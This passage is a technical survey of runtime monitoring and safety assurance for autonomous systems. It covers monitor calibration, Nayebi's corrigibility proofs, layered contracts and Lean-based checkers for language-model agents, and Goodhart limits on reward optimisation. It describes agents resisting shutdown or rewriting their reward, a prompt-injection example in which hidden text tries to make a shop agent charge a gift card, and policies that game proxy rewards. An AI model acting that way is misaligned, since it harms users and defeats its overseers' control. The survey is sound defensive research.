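TaxiNet's monitor can determine whether its assumption holds because it reads the network's estimates directly. Many other assumptions concern quantities that no instrument measures exactly. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and uses sonar to avoid obstacles. One assumption in its safety proof is that the obstacle detector's distance error stays below a fixed bound. Checking this would require the true distance, which the vehicle does not know, so a monitor can only compute a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the assumption holds.

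The vehicle's proof needs several assumptions, but not all of them matter at every moment. If the detector has found an obstacle, the assumption that it never misses one is irrelevant. If it has found nothing, the accuracy of its distance estimates is irrelevant, because the controller is not using them. Engineers can write these relationships as a logical formula so that the monitor doesn't raise alarms about assumptions that currently have no effect on safety.

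Confidence Composition is a method that turns this idea into a single number, the confidence that the safety proof applies at this moment. It has three steps:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is enough to prove safety. If the vehicle needs both an accurate motion model and a suitable position, the formula joins them with "and". If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it joins them with "or".
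2. Build a monitor for each assumption, and adjust its readings until they match how often the assumption holds.
3. Combine the readings with a function that suits the formula.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

The second step depends on calibration. A monitor is perfectly calibrated if, among all the occasions when it reads 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time, and likewise for every other reading. Ruchkin and colleagues use three measures of how far a monitor M falls short of this for an assumption A:

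- Expected calibration error is the average gap between the reading and the true frequency, E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ].
- Maximum calibration error is the largest such gap, max |Pr(A | M = p) − p| over all readings p.
- Conservative calibration error is the largest overstatement, max [p − Pr(A | M = p)].

For example, suppose a monitor reads 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The assumption holds 84% of the time when it reads 0.9 and 60% of the time when it reads 0.5. The gaps are 0.06 and 0.10, so the expected error is 0.08 and the maximum error is 0.10. The conservative error is 0.06 because it counts only overstatements, and the larger gap is an understatement. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced this measure because a missed alarm may be unsafe, whereas a false alarm is safe.

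To reduce these errors, they use a standard technique called Platt scaling. It replaces a reading m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d are constants fitted to recorded runs in which the engineers know whether the assumption held. The fitting can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. This makes the monitor more cautious but usually less accurate on average.

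Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. If an assumption holds 70% of the time, a monitor that always reads 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish the times when the assumption holds from the times when it fails.

### Combining two readings

When the proof depends on two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their monitors' readings is to multiply them. If one monitor reads 0.9 and the other 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. This would be exactly right if both monitors were perfectly calibrated and the assumptions were independent.

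Real monitors have errors, and the proved lower bound is much less than 0.72. Suppose each monitor's calibration error is at most 0.05. The theorem uses only the product of the two readings. Neither reading can be above 1, so a product of 0.72 implies that each is at least 0.72. Each assumption therefore holds with probability at least 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67. Under the theorem's independence conditions, both hold with probability at least 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45.

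Most of this drop comes from the method of proof. Even for two perfectly calibrated monitors, the theorem would give only 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. The bound is tighter when the product is high. A product of 0.95 has a lower bound of 0.81, while a product of 0.55 has a lower bound of 0.25. Ruchkin and colleagues warn against trusting low products to be conservative, and suggest squaring the product as a more cautious alternative.

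They also bound the product's expected calibration error. It is at most the larger of 4c₁c₂ and

s₁s₂ + c₁ + c₂ + c₁c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the monitors' maximum calibration errors and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of their readings. With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14. A weighted average of the readings has a far worse bound, never below 0.5. If one monitor correctly reads 1 and the other correctly reads 0, their plain average is 0.5, although there is no chance that both assumptions hold.

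### From assumptions to safety

These bounds concern the probability that the assumptions hold, but an operator wants to know the probability that the system is safe. The two can differ because a system may be safe even when the assumptions fail.

The gap in expected error depends on how often this happens. Let e₁ be the earlier limit on how often the system is safe when its behaviour falls outside the model, and e₂ the limit for behaviour inside the model but outside the assumptions. If the combined monitor has an expected calibration error of e₃ for the assumptions, its expected error for safety is at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃. If e₁ and e₂ are both 0.05 and e₃ is 0.10, the bound is 0.20.

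The conservative bound does not depend on e₁ or e₂. The verification shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. If the combined monitor overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by at most e, it therefore overstates the probability of safety by at most e. Suppose the assumptions hold with probability 0.7, and the system is also safe 40% of the time when they fail. The true probability of safety is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A monitor that gives an estimate of 0.7 understates this by 0.12, which does not count toward the conservative error because that error measures only overstatement.

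The conservative bound is more practical for a safety argument because it doesn't require engineers to measure how often a system is safe when its assumptions fail, which they can rarely do. They still need a valid proof and a monitor that at most slightly overestimates how likely the assumptions are to hold.

### When assumptions fail together

The theorems about combining monitors also require two kinds of independence. Once the combined reading is known, learning that one assumption holds must not change the probability of the other. Once the reading from an assumption's own monitor is known, the combined reading must add no information about that assumption. The bound on expected error also requires that knowing the combined reading does not make the individual readings more variable. Ruchkin and colleagues found this last condition difficult to prove, but it held in all their experiments.

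A shared cause of failure can break these conditions, and the formula determines whether the resulting estimate is too low or too high. Suppose one assumption holds 90% of the time and another 80%. If they are independent, both hold 72% of the time. If whatever breaks the more reliable one always breaks the other too, both hold 80% of the time, so the product understates the probability. For two redundant sensors with the same reliabilities, where one working sensor is enough, assuming independence overstates the success rate, giving 98% when the shared cause makes it 90%. In an extreme case, the two identical units on Ariane 5 failed from the same error.

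Ruchkin and colleagues write that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. That warning is correct for redundant sensors. But when the proof needs both assumptions to hold, a shared cause alone makes the product of their probabilities a more conservative estimate.

A cause that also misleads the monitors is more dangerous. In murky water, blurred sonar images can make the underwater vehicle's detector miss real obstacles, report false ones and misjudge distances, all at once. Monitors that rely on the same images may indicate that the assumptions hold just when they fail, and no rule for combining the monitors' readings can correct that. The position paper on the underwater vehicle therefore recommends a joint probabilistic model for all the assumptions about one component.

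### Two case studies

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems, each with a neural-network controller and two assumptions. The first was a mountain car, a common test problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up speed by rolling back and forth in a valley. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top of the hill within 110 steps. One assumption was that the car's starting position and sensor errors were in the range the proof covered. The other was that its motion matched the verified model, which assumed the gentler of two possible hills. The researchers recorded 2,002 runs.

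The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. One monitor estimated whether its position and heading were in the verified range, and the other estimated whether its recent movements matched the model. In about a third of the 194 runs, a fin got stuck and limited how sharply the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a higher reading to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

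| Monitor | Mountain car: expected calibration error | Mountain car: AUC | Underwater vehicle: expected calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.742 | 0.188 | 0.807 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |
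| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.760 | 0.140 | 0.917 |

For the mountain car, multiplying the readings roughly halved the calibration error. For the underwater vehicle, the product was hardly better calibrated than the state monitor alone, and the difference was well within the variation between test runs. Every combination ranked cases better than either single monitor. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate need data from both monitors at once, while the product lets separate teams build and calibrate their monitors independently. Despite this extra data, the Bayesian estimate had the worst calibration of all on the mountain car.

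Broken assumptions were a good indicator of danger in both systems. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%.

Attempts to make the monitors more cautious had mixed results. A heavier penalty on overconfidence reduced the product's largest overstatement of safety for the underwater vehicle from 0.184 to below zero, so on average the product no longer overstated safety at any level of confidence. But its expected calibration error rose to 0.31, almost three times as large as before. For the mountain car, the largest overstatement fell only from 0.18 to 0.176. The model monitor had become more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%, the range in which an operator is most likely to rely on it. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

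Both systems needed only two assumptions, and the theorems on combining monitors cover only that case. Extending the theorems to three or more assumptions is an open problem, so a safety argument with a dozen would not yet have a proved bound of this kind.

### The monitor's own assumptions

A monitor is calibrated on past data, so its calibration is also valid only under conditions like those in the data. If engineers calibrate an underwater monitor in clear water, a score of 0.9 may mean something quite different in murky water. Zheng and colleagues add that a monitor is only as valid as the representations it reads. For example, a rule about obstacles doesn't help if the software that labels obstacles in sonar images is wrong.

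Engineers can measure how unusual the current inputs are and adjust the confidence accordingly. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) takes this approach for systems that predict their own safety from camera images. A predictor first estimates the probability of safety as if the images were normal. A calibration function then corrects the estimate using separate measurements of how far the images have shifted from normal.

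In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead weaken the guarantee when its assumptions become doubtful. From recorded runs, they build a model that gives a range, rather than a single value, for the probability of each perception error. They prove that any system within those ranges is safe with probability at least 1 − β. When the system moves to a new environment, they collect new runs there and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true error rates are still within the ranges. If β is 0.05 and γ is 0.1, they can claim with 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 95% of the time. If the new environment looks less like the old one, the 90% falls while the 95% stays the same, so an engineer can see which part of the argument has weakened. The method needs data from the new environment before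 deployment, so it does not replace a monitor that works from moment to moment.

### Assumptions about neural networks

All these methods start from a list of assumptions, and a monitor cannot check an assumption that nobody has written down. The survey by Li and colleagues, which supplied the formula connecting proofs to real systems, indicates how incomplete such lists are. It covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance. The researchers labelled each of the 423 assumptions by subject, giving some several labels.

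Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the labels. This included the choice of mathematical description (35.5% of all labels), how well the model matches the real system (14.3%), and the behaviour and architecture of neural networks (about 4%). Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels, but papers that guaranteed safety seldom stated what they assumed about perception.

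Many of the systems these papers studied included neural networks. Most papers treated the network as an ordinary mathematical function, such as a smooth one, without stating what the proof required of that particular network. The few explicit assumptions were usually about properties set in training, such as a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. When a guarantee fails in such a system, it is hard to tell whether the network caused the failure.

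The 4% may be an underestimate. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions by hand, and they acknowledge that some may have been misplaced in their broad category for mathematical descriptions. Authors may also have left out assumptions to meet page limits. Even so, an engineer can't use a paper to build a monitor for an assumption it leaves out. Li and colleagues ask researchers to report at least a few measurable facts about each network, such as its Lipschitz bound, its calibration error and the limits of its operating domain. They also recommend benchmarks that change only the network, which would show whether a guarantee depends on the network at all.

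## Writing an assumption as a requirement

A list of assumptions shows when a proof applies, but engineers can act on the list only after they decide how to measure each condition, where to set its limit, and what to do when a system crosses that limit. The procedure below combines practices used for the bridges, vehicles, aircraft and reactors already described, and is not an established standard.

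Each assumption gets a record with six entries. The example in the table is a car that must stop before an obstacle. The proof that it will stop assumes its brakes can slow it at 3 m/s² or more.

| Entry | What to write | Braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A statement that some observation could show to be false | The road ahead allows braking of 3 m/s² or more |
| Quantity | What the system will actually measure | Friction, estimated from how much the tyres slip |
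| Threshold and margin | The limit, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay | Treat any estimate below 3.5 m/s² as a violation, because estimates can be 0.5 too high |
| Time of check | Design, training, release or operation | Operation, several times a second |
| Action on violation | A fallback that still works when the condition is false | Slow to a speed that is safe with weaker braking |
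| Authority to waive | Who may let the system continue, and on what evidence | Nobody during a journey; engineers may change the limit after a new analysis |

The limiting conditions in a nuclear plant's licence already include most of these entries. The same kind of record could set a limit on how far to optimise an imperfect reward or how fragile an argument in an AI debate may be.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes that a monitor should report one of three results: established, violated or unknown. "Unknown" covers missing, outdated and ambiguous evidence, which a pass-or-fail check might count as a pass. Gopinath also warns that a condition that held when measured may fail during the next action, so the margin has to cover the time between checks. The fallback must not depend on the condition that has just failed, which is what happened on Ariane 5.

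Engineers should also check that the assumptions can all be true together, because a contradictory set lets them prove anything. In Gopinath's example, a designer cannot promise that operators can always withdraw an agent's permissions if the interface lets the agent disable every way of doing so. Zheng and colleagues add that such records need version numbers, since a record written for one model may be wrong after retraining.

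### Two questions for sorting assumptions

Engineers can enforce some conditions by construction, such as a cap on how far training moves a policy. They can measure others directly, as TaxiNet's monitor does when it reads the network's estimates. Often they have only a proxy for the condition, as when an underwater vehicle uses sonar images to estimate whether its obstacle detector is accurate. The link between the proxy and the condition is then a further assumption, which needs its own record.

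Some conditions cannot be measured, such as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's assumption that a population of requirements captures what people want from a system. A threshold for such a condition would be meaningless, so the developer has to restrict the system's use, make weaker claims about it, or name someone who accepts the risk.

The other question is what happens if the condition fails. Sometimes the system only becomes less useful. If TaxiNet's network makes more mistakes than expected, the monitor aborts more runs and the operators notice. In other cases the protection disappears while everything seems normal, as when the road gets wet and the car's controller still calculates a margin of 10 m. These silent failures deserve the most attention, especially when nobody can measure the condition directly.

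### Corrigibility as a worked example

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that an agent with a certain kind of objective is corrigible under certain conditions, which are explicit enough to apply the procedure to.

Nayebi uses five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from pressing the off switch, and must not press it itself. Any agents it creates must also accept shutdown. Unless it has been asked to shut down, the agent must pursue its task.

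No ordinary reward can secure all five in every environment. Nayebi considers environments where the agent can shut down and earn nothing more, set its own reward to a constant higher than any it could otherwise earn, or enter states that people consider catastrophic but that have a positive proxy reward. An agent that maximises its total reward will resist shutdown whenever it expects to earn more by continuing, and will rewrite its reward whenever it can.

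Nayebi's alternative has five separate scores:

1. Deference, U₁, is +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself off.
2. Switch access, U₂, is 0 if the agent's estimate of whether the off switch works stays the same, and negative if the estimate changes.
3. Truthfulness, U₃, is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution, U₄, runs from 0 for no side effects down to −1. It depends on how much the agent changes a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works.
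5. Task usefulness, U₅, lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights α get smaller from left to right. The sum is a single number, but the gaps between the weights stop the agent from trading safety for success at its task. Nayebi analyses only situations where the formula stays fixed, so the positive results do not cover an agent that can rewrite it.

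### What Nayebi proves for one decision

The simplest case is a one-round game in which the assistant and a human each see part of the situation. The assistant may send a message. It then acts at once (which disables the off switch), shuts itself off, or proposes an action and waits. If it waits, the human either approves the action or shuts the assistant down.

Suppose B is 1 and any side effect costs the full point for caution. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. Consider an assistant that acts without asking. If it waited instead, its deference score would rise from −1 to +1, which is worth 14 points. At worst it would lose 8 points for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for the task, a total of 13. Waiting is therefore always better by at least 1 point. Nayebi calls this margin Δ₁:

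Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

The same reasoning gives a margin of 3 points for telling the truth (Δ₂) and 1 point for avoiding side effects (Δ₃). Every optimal policy therefore waits for approval, leaves the switch working, says only true things and avoids side effects, and only then tries to do the task well.

This is a practical burden, since a person has to answer every proposal. It also does not ensure a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, the task has a value of −2, shutdown has a value of −1, and the human approves everything. The human ends up with −2 even though the assistant is perfectly corrigible. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human always shuts the assistant down when the proposed action is worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

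### Errors in learning and planning

A trained agent would have only approximate versions of the scores and would not maximise them perfectly. Nayebi allows for two errors. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned total and the true total in any possible history of the game. The control error, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent's expected true total falls short of the best possible. The probability that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or causes side effects is then at most

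(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

With the weights above, the second factor is about 2.33. Suppose there is no control error and each score is wrong by at most 0.001. The weighted total can then be wrong by 0.02, and the bound on failure is about 19%. Multiplying the first four weights by ten lowers the bound to 7%. But larger weights also magnify errors in the safety scores, so with these proportions the bound never falls below about 6.6%.

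The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst-case error. A truthfulness score could be accurate in almost every conversation and badly wrong in a few unusual ones. Its average error would be small, but ε_model would be large, making the bound useless. The control error has a similar problem, because Nayebi defines it in terms of the true scores and developers have only the learned ones.

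### Many decisions

Over many rounds, a choice now can affect all later rounds. Nayebi discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round and requires each margin to exceed the largest possible later loss, 2Sγ/(1 − γ). Here S is α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, which is 20 in the example.

This condition is very restrictive. Nayebi states in an appendix that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 at best, but the order of the weights makes the limit lower. The margin for caution is less than α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away would then count for less than 1/81 of an immediate one, and the agent would hardly plan ahead. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow larger values of γ, but does not work out the margins for that case.

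The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds, T. It includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

because a mistake in a late round barely lowers the discounted total, and so a nearly optimal agent can make one at little cost. At γ = 1/9 the factor is 91 for three rounds and about 436 million for ten. For the ten-round bound to fall below 100%, the errors would have to be smaller than about two billionths of the smallest margin.

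The multi-round guarantee of benefit to people is even weaker. It holds despite errors only if the lowest expected task score in any safe history is greater than B. B is the highest possible score, so the theorem as written allows for no errors.

Nayebi also proves that whether an agent will ever break the corrigibility rules is undecidable, like the alignment question that Großmann describes. This matters if an attacker modifies an agent or an agent creates a different one. It is feasible to check a limited number of steps by simulating the agent many times. But the test in Nayebi's proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass. To rule out rare violations, a developer would need a much lower threshold and many more runs.

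### The completed record

Nayebi supplies the conditions in the table below. The other entries are one reasonable way to complete the record.

| Condition | Measurement | Threshold and margin | When checked | Action on violation | Who may waive | Can anyone certify it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and discount leave positive margins | Calculate Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ | Each above the largest later loss, with room for learning error | Design | Choose new values | Nobody | Yes, by arithmetic |
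| Learned scores are nearly right in every history | Largest error testers can find | Far below the smallest margin | Training, release | Retrain the scores | Nobody | **No current training method can** |
| The policy is nearly optimal | Gain from the best alternative policy testers can find | Far below the smallest margin | Training, release | Train further or restore a checkpoint | Nobody | **No current training method can** |
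| Nobody alters the scores or weights | Compare them with the approved copy | Exact match | Training, operation | Shut down and restore | Nobody | Only for known routes of access |
| New agents inherit the scores and weights | Compare each new agent with the approved copy | Exact match | Operation | Block the launch | Nobody | Yes, if software controls every launch |
| The off switch works | Scheduled shutdown tests | Every test succeeds | Release, operation | Cut the agent's access another way | A safety officer, for a short repair period | Only at the time of the test |
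| The human rejects harmful proposals | Answers to harmful proposals that testers plant | Rejects all of them | Operation | Pause, or add a second reviewer | A safety officer, with a second reviewer in place | **No, and training the agent cannot secure it** |

Testers can find errors in the learned scores, but they can't show that they have found the largest one. Searching for better policies likewise reveals only part of the control error. Both conditions can also fail without anyone noticing. For example, if the truthfulness score is faulty, an agent could mislead people and still receive the highest score.

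Nayebi proposes a measurable signal for each score, such as fact-checking for truthfulness and, for caution, distances between the model's internal representations. Nayebi says the signals for truthfulness and caution work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours will need much richer data. However, the theorem requires accuracy in every history, which more data alone cannot establish.

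### Contracts for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to plan and then acts through software tools or a robot. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks for such agents. Each layer has an assumption, a guarantee, a monitor and a fallback, and its guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

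In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check that the residents are well, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. The language model turns these instructions into a plan.

The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves. It assumes that the caregiver has authority to make the request, and guarantees that the plan includes only permitted rooms and breaks no rules. For example, it would reject a plan to enter a room during a rest period, or send the plan back for clarification.

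The operational layer checks whether the developers have approved the robot to operate in the current conditions. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer removes that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only below a set speed. If conditions get much worse, the robot goes into a safe state or a person takes over.

The functional layer controls the robot's movements, on the assumption that the operational layer has done its job. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and uses a control barrier function to limit the force of the robot's arm. When it detects furniture blocking the way in Room 18, it sends an updated map back up so the system can revise the plan.

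Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the information arrives in three stages: the rules before the robot moves, the surroundings once its sensors are on, and the movements as they happen. The number partly depends on how one counts, since they would describe a single program that made all the checks in order as three layers with hidden boundaries. Separate layers do have a practical advantage, because testers can measure how often each one fails.

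### How risk accumulates

In an example with invented but plausible figures, the user, operational and functional layers meet their guarantees with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. In the worst case, their failures never overlap, and the chance of at least one failure is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the robot is safe with probability at least 0.77. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.787. It could rise to 0.857 if the earlier layers remove plans that would have caused failures in later ones.

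Strong layers cannot make up for a weak one. If failing sensors lower the operational layer's figure to 0.75, the minimum drops to 0.62. Raising the other two layers' figures to 0.99 increases the minimum only to 0.73.

The same sum applies to any list of assumptions. If ten assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, and nobody knows how their failures are related, the probability that all ten hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.90. If the failures were independent, the probability would be about 0.904. If the assumptions always failed together, it would be 0.99, but an engineer would need evidence of that. To guarantee 0.99 for all ten without such evidence, each has to hold with probability 0.999. With a hundred assumptions at 0.99, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

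A condition that engineers enforce by construction adds almost nothing to this sum, which is a good reason to prefer construction to monitoring. The sum works for any number of assumptions, unlike the theorems about combining two monitors' readings. But it requires the true probabilities, and nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate them for language-model agents.

The three-layer architecture leaves that premise unproved. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, so its steps are not the independent samples that standard statistics requires. If one language model supports several layers, a single flaw can make them all fail. The probabilities may also change when the surroundings change or the developer updates the model. Bensalem and colleagues therefore call their formulas a target for certification, not certificates usable today.

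### Checking proofs at run time

Other proposals use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a program that checks every action an agent proposes against a written policy before the action takes effect.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange an item, and the data the agent reads contains an attacker's hidden instruction to charge the price difference to a gift card. LeanGuard checks the charge against the shop's own records and ignores any claims from the agent or the hidden text. The records show that the customer has not confirmed the exchange and that the card is not on the customer's account, so LeanGuard blocks the charge.

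LeanGuard allows an action only if the policy permits that type of action, every requirement holds and no prohibition applies. It blocks the action if evidence is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the checking program follows the written policy for every possible history. Lean checks this proof once, when they build the policy, so each action needs only a quick evaluation.

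They tested five language models on simulated customer-service tasks. Without LeanGuard, the models carried out at least 33 actions that the policy forbids. With it, they carried out none, and their success rate fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its refusals. In a separate test, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents in that test had permission only to read data, and their success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

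The guarantee has three premises that the Lean proof does not establish: the records must match reality, every action with consequences must pass through LeanGuard, and the written policy must be right. A developer can enforce the second by giving the agent no other route to its tools. Missing records only make the agent less useful, because LeanGuard blocks actions that need them. Wrong records or a badly written policy can let a harmful action through unnoticed.

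The tests give a rough idea of how large the last problem is. Sankar and colleagues had another language model judge whether the agents had broken the original policy, which is in ordinary English and covers more than the Lean version. The judge found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it and its explanations. The judge makes mistakes too, but the result suggests that many violations were of rules the Lean policy left out.

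*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger assumption about the language model itself. It uses Lean to prove that each step of an agent's plan receives what it needs from earlier steps. The proof assumes that the model can then complete each step correctly, although the model is the part of the system most likely to fail. Wang and colleagues check this assumption only afterwards, on records of what the agent did, and partly by asking another language model. Plans that passed verification still performed better, by an average of 11.94%.

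Two proposals from July 2026 list their unproved premises. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean to check a model of how agents receive and use permissions. It assumes that whoever issues the permissions is honest, that identifiers are unique, and that claims come from where they appear to. *Proof of Execution* (2026) concerns records that show whether an agent's action was authorised. Its bound on the chance of a forged record includes separate terms for failures in deployment, so an engineer can see how much each one adds to the risk.

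Gopinath proposes a network of Lean checkers, each responsible for one part of a larger system. Lean has verified the underlying mathematics, but nobody has built the network or proved that a real one, including its effects on the outside world, would match the model.

One of Gopinath's examples also shows how a proof can hold while a supervisor gets an unwelcome result. Two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor signs only for totals up to 5. After the first agent spends 2, the supervisor signs and lets the second agent act on its own. The second agent spends 6. The checker accepts the total of 8 because it is within the budget, but the supervisor would have refused to sign for it.

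## Limits on optimising an imperfect reward

Training on a proxy reward often improves performance on the true goal at first and then worsens it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it. Exam scores, for example, are a fair guide to what students know until the stakes are so high that some students cheat.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the designer wants to reduce everyone's total travel time. The proxy is average speed, which is a good guide as long as cars behave like human drivers. The self-driving cars trained on this proxy learned to stop on the on-ramps. The motorway flowed freely and average speed rose, but the drivers stuck on the ramps had extremely long journeys.

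### How far training has moved a policy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much a policy's choices differ from those of a base model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. For each response y, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average over the responses the new policy gives:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

Suppose the base model answers formally half the time and casually the other half, and training makes it answer formally 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

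In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The policy then maximises

E[U] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where U is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from responses much like the base model's, so it should be most accurate when the policy stays nearby.

A policy's occupancy measure gives, for each state and action, the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps counting for less. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, this adds no information beyond the probabilities of the replies. For an agent that acts many times, it also shows which states the agent reaches, and small changes in the agent's actions can add up to very different states. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base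 policy at each step, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty can protect the true goal. It writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, and light-tailed otherwise.

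"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit. Suppose the base model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so rewards above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise acts like the base model, raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces rewards above one million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 15, but with a KL divergence of 0.0003.

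This doesn't work with a light tail. If the base model earns a reward above t with probability e^(−t), each of those two policies gains about 10 and has a KL divergence of about 10.

If the true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model has almost the same average true value as that model. When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some of these policies can therefore score arbitrarily high on the reward while gaining almost no true value over the base model. The proof applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and each token is added to the text so far.

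The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which could leave room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds the divergence fixed. A policy that already gets most of its reward from rare errors can then gain more by making those errors more extreme and letting its other responses get worse than by keeping those responses good.

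### Light-tailed, independent errors

Optimisation helps when the error in the reward is light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β), where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent, the e^(X/β) factor makes responses with large errors more likely but does not change the average true value. If V is also normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average under the best policy is 1/β, which is 1 when β is 1 and 10 when β is 0.1.

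Similar results hold without the penalty, for a procedure that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold and then raises the threshold. Under slightly stronger conditions, the average value returns to the base model's if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed and independent.

### Between the two theorems

The errors of real reward models are probably not independent of the true value, and no general theorem covers errors that are light-tailed but dependent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which optimisation stops helping. The true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with values between −1 and 1 get an error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. Although the error averages zero at every value, as the threshold on the proxy rises, almost every response that passes has a value between −1 and 1 and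 a large error. The average true value of the passing responses therefore approaches a limit. Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but it should be 1, because among the responses with errors, those with values near 1 need the least error to pass.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, solve the case where value and error are jointly normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average value of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

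m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

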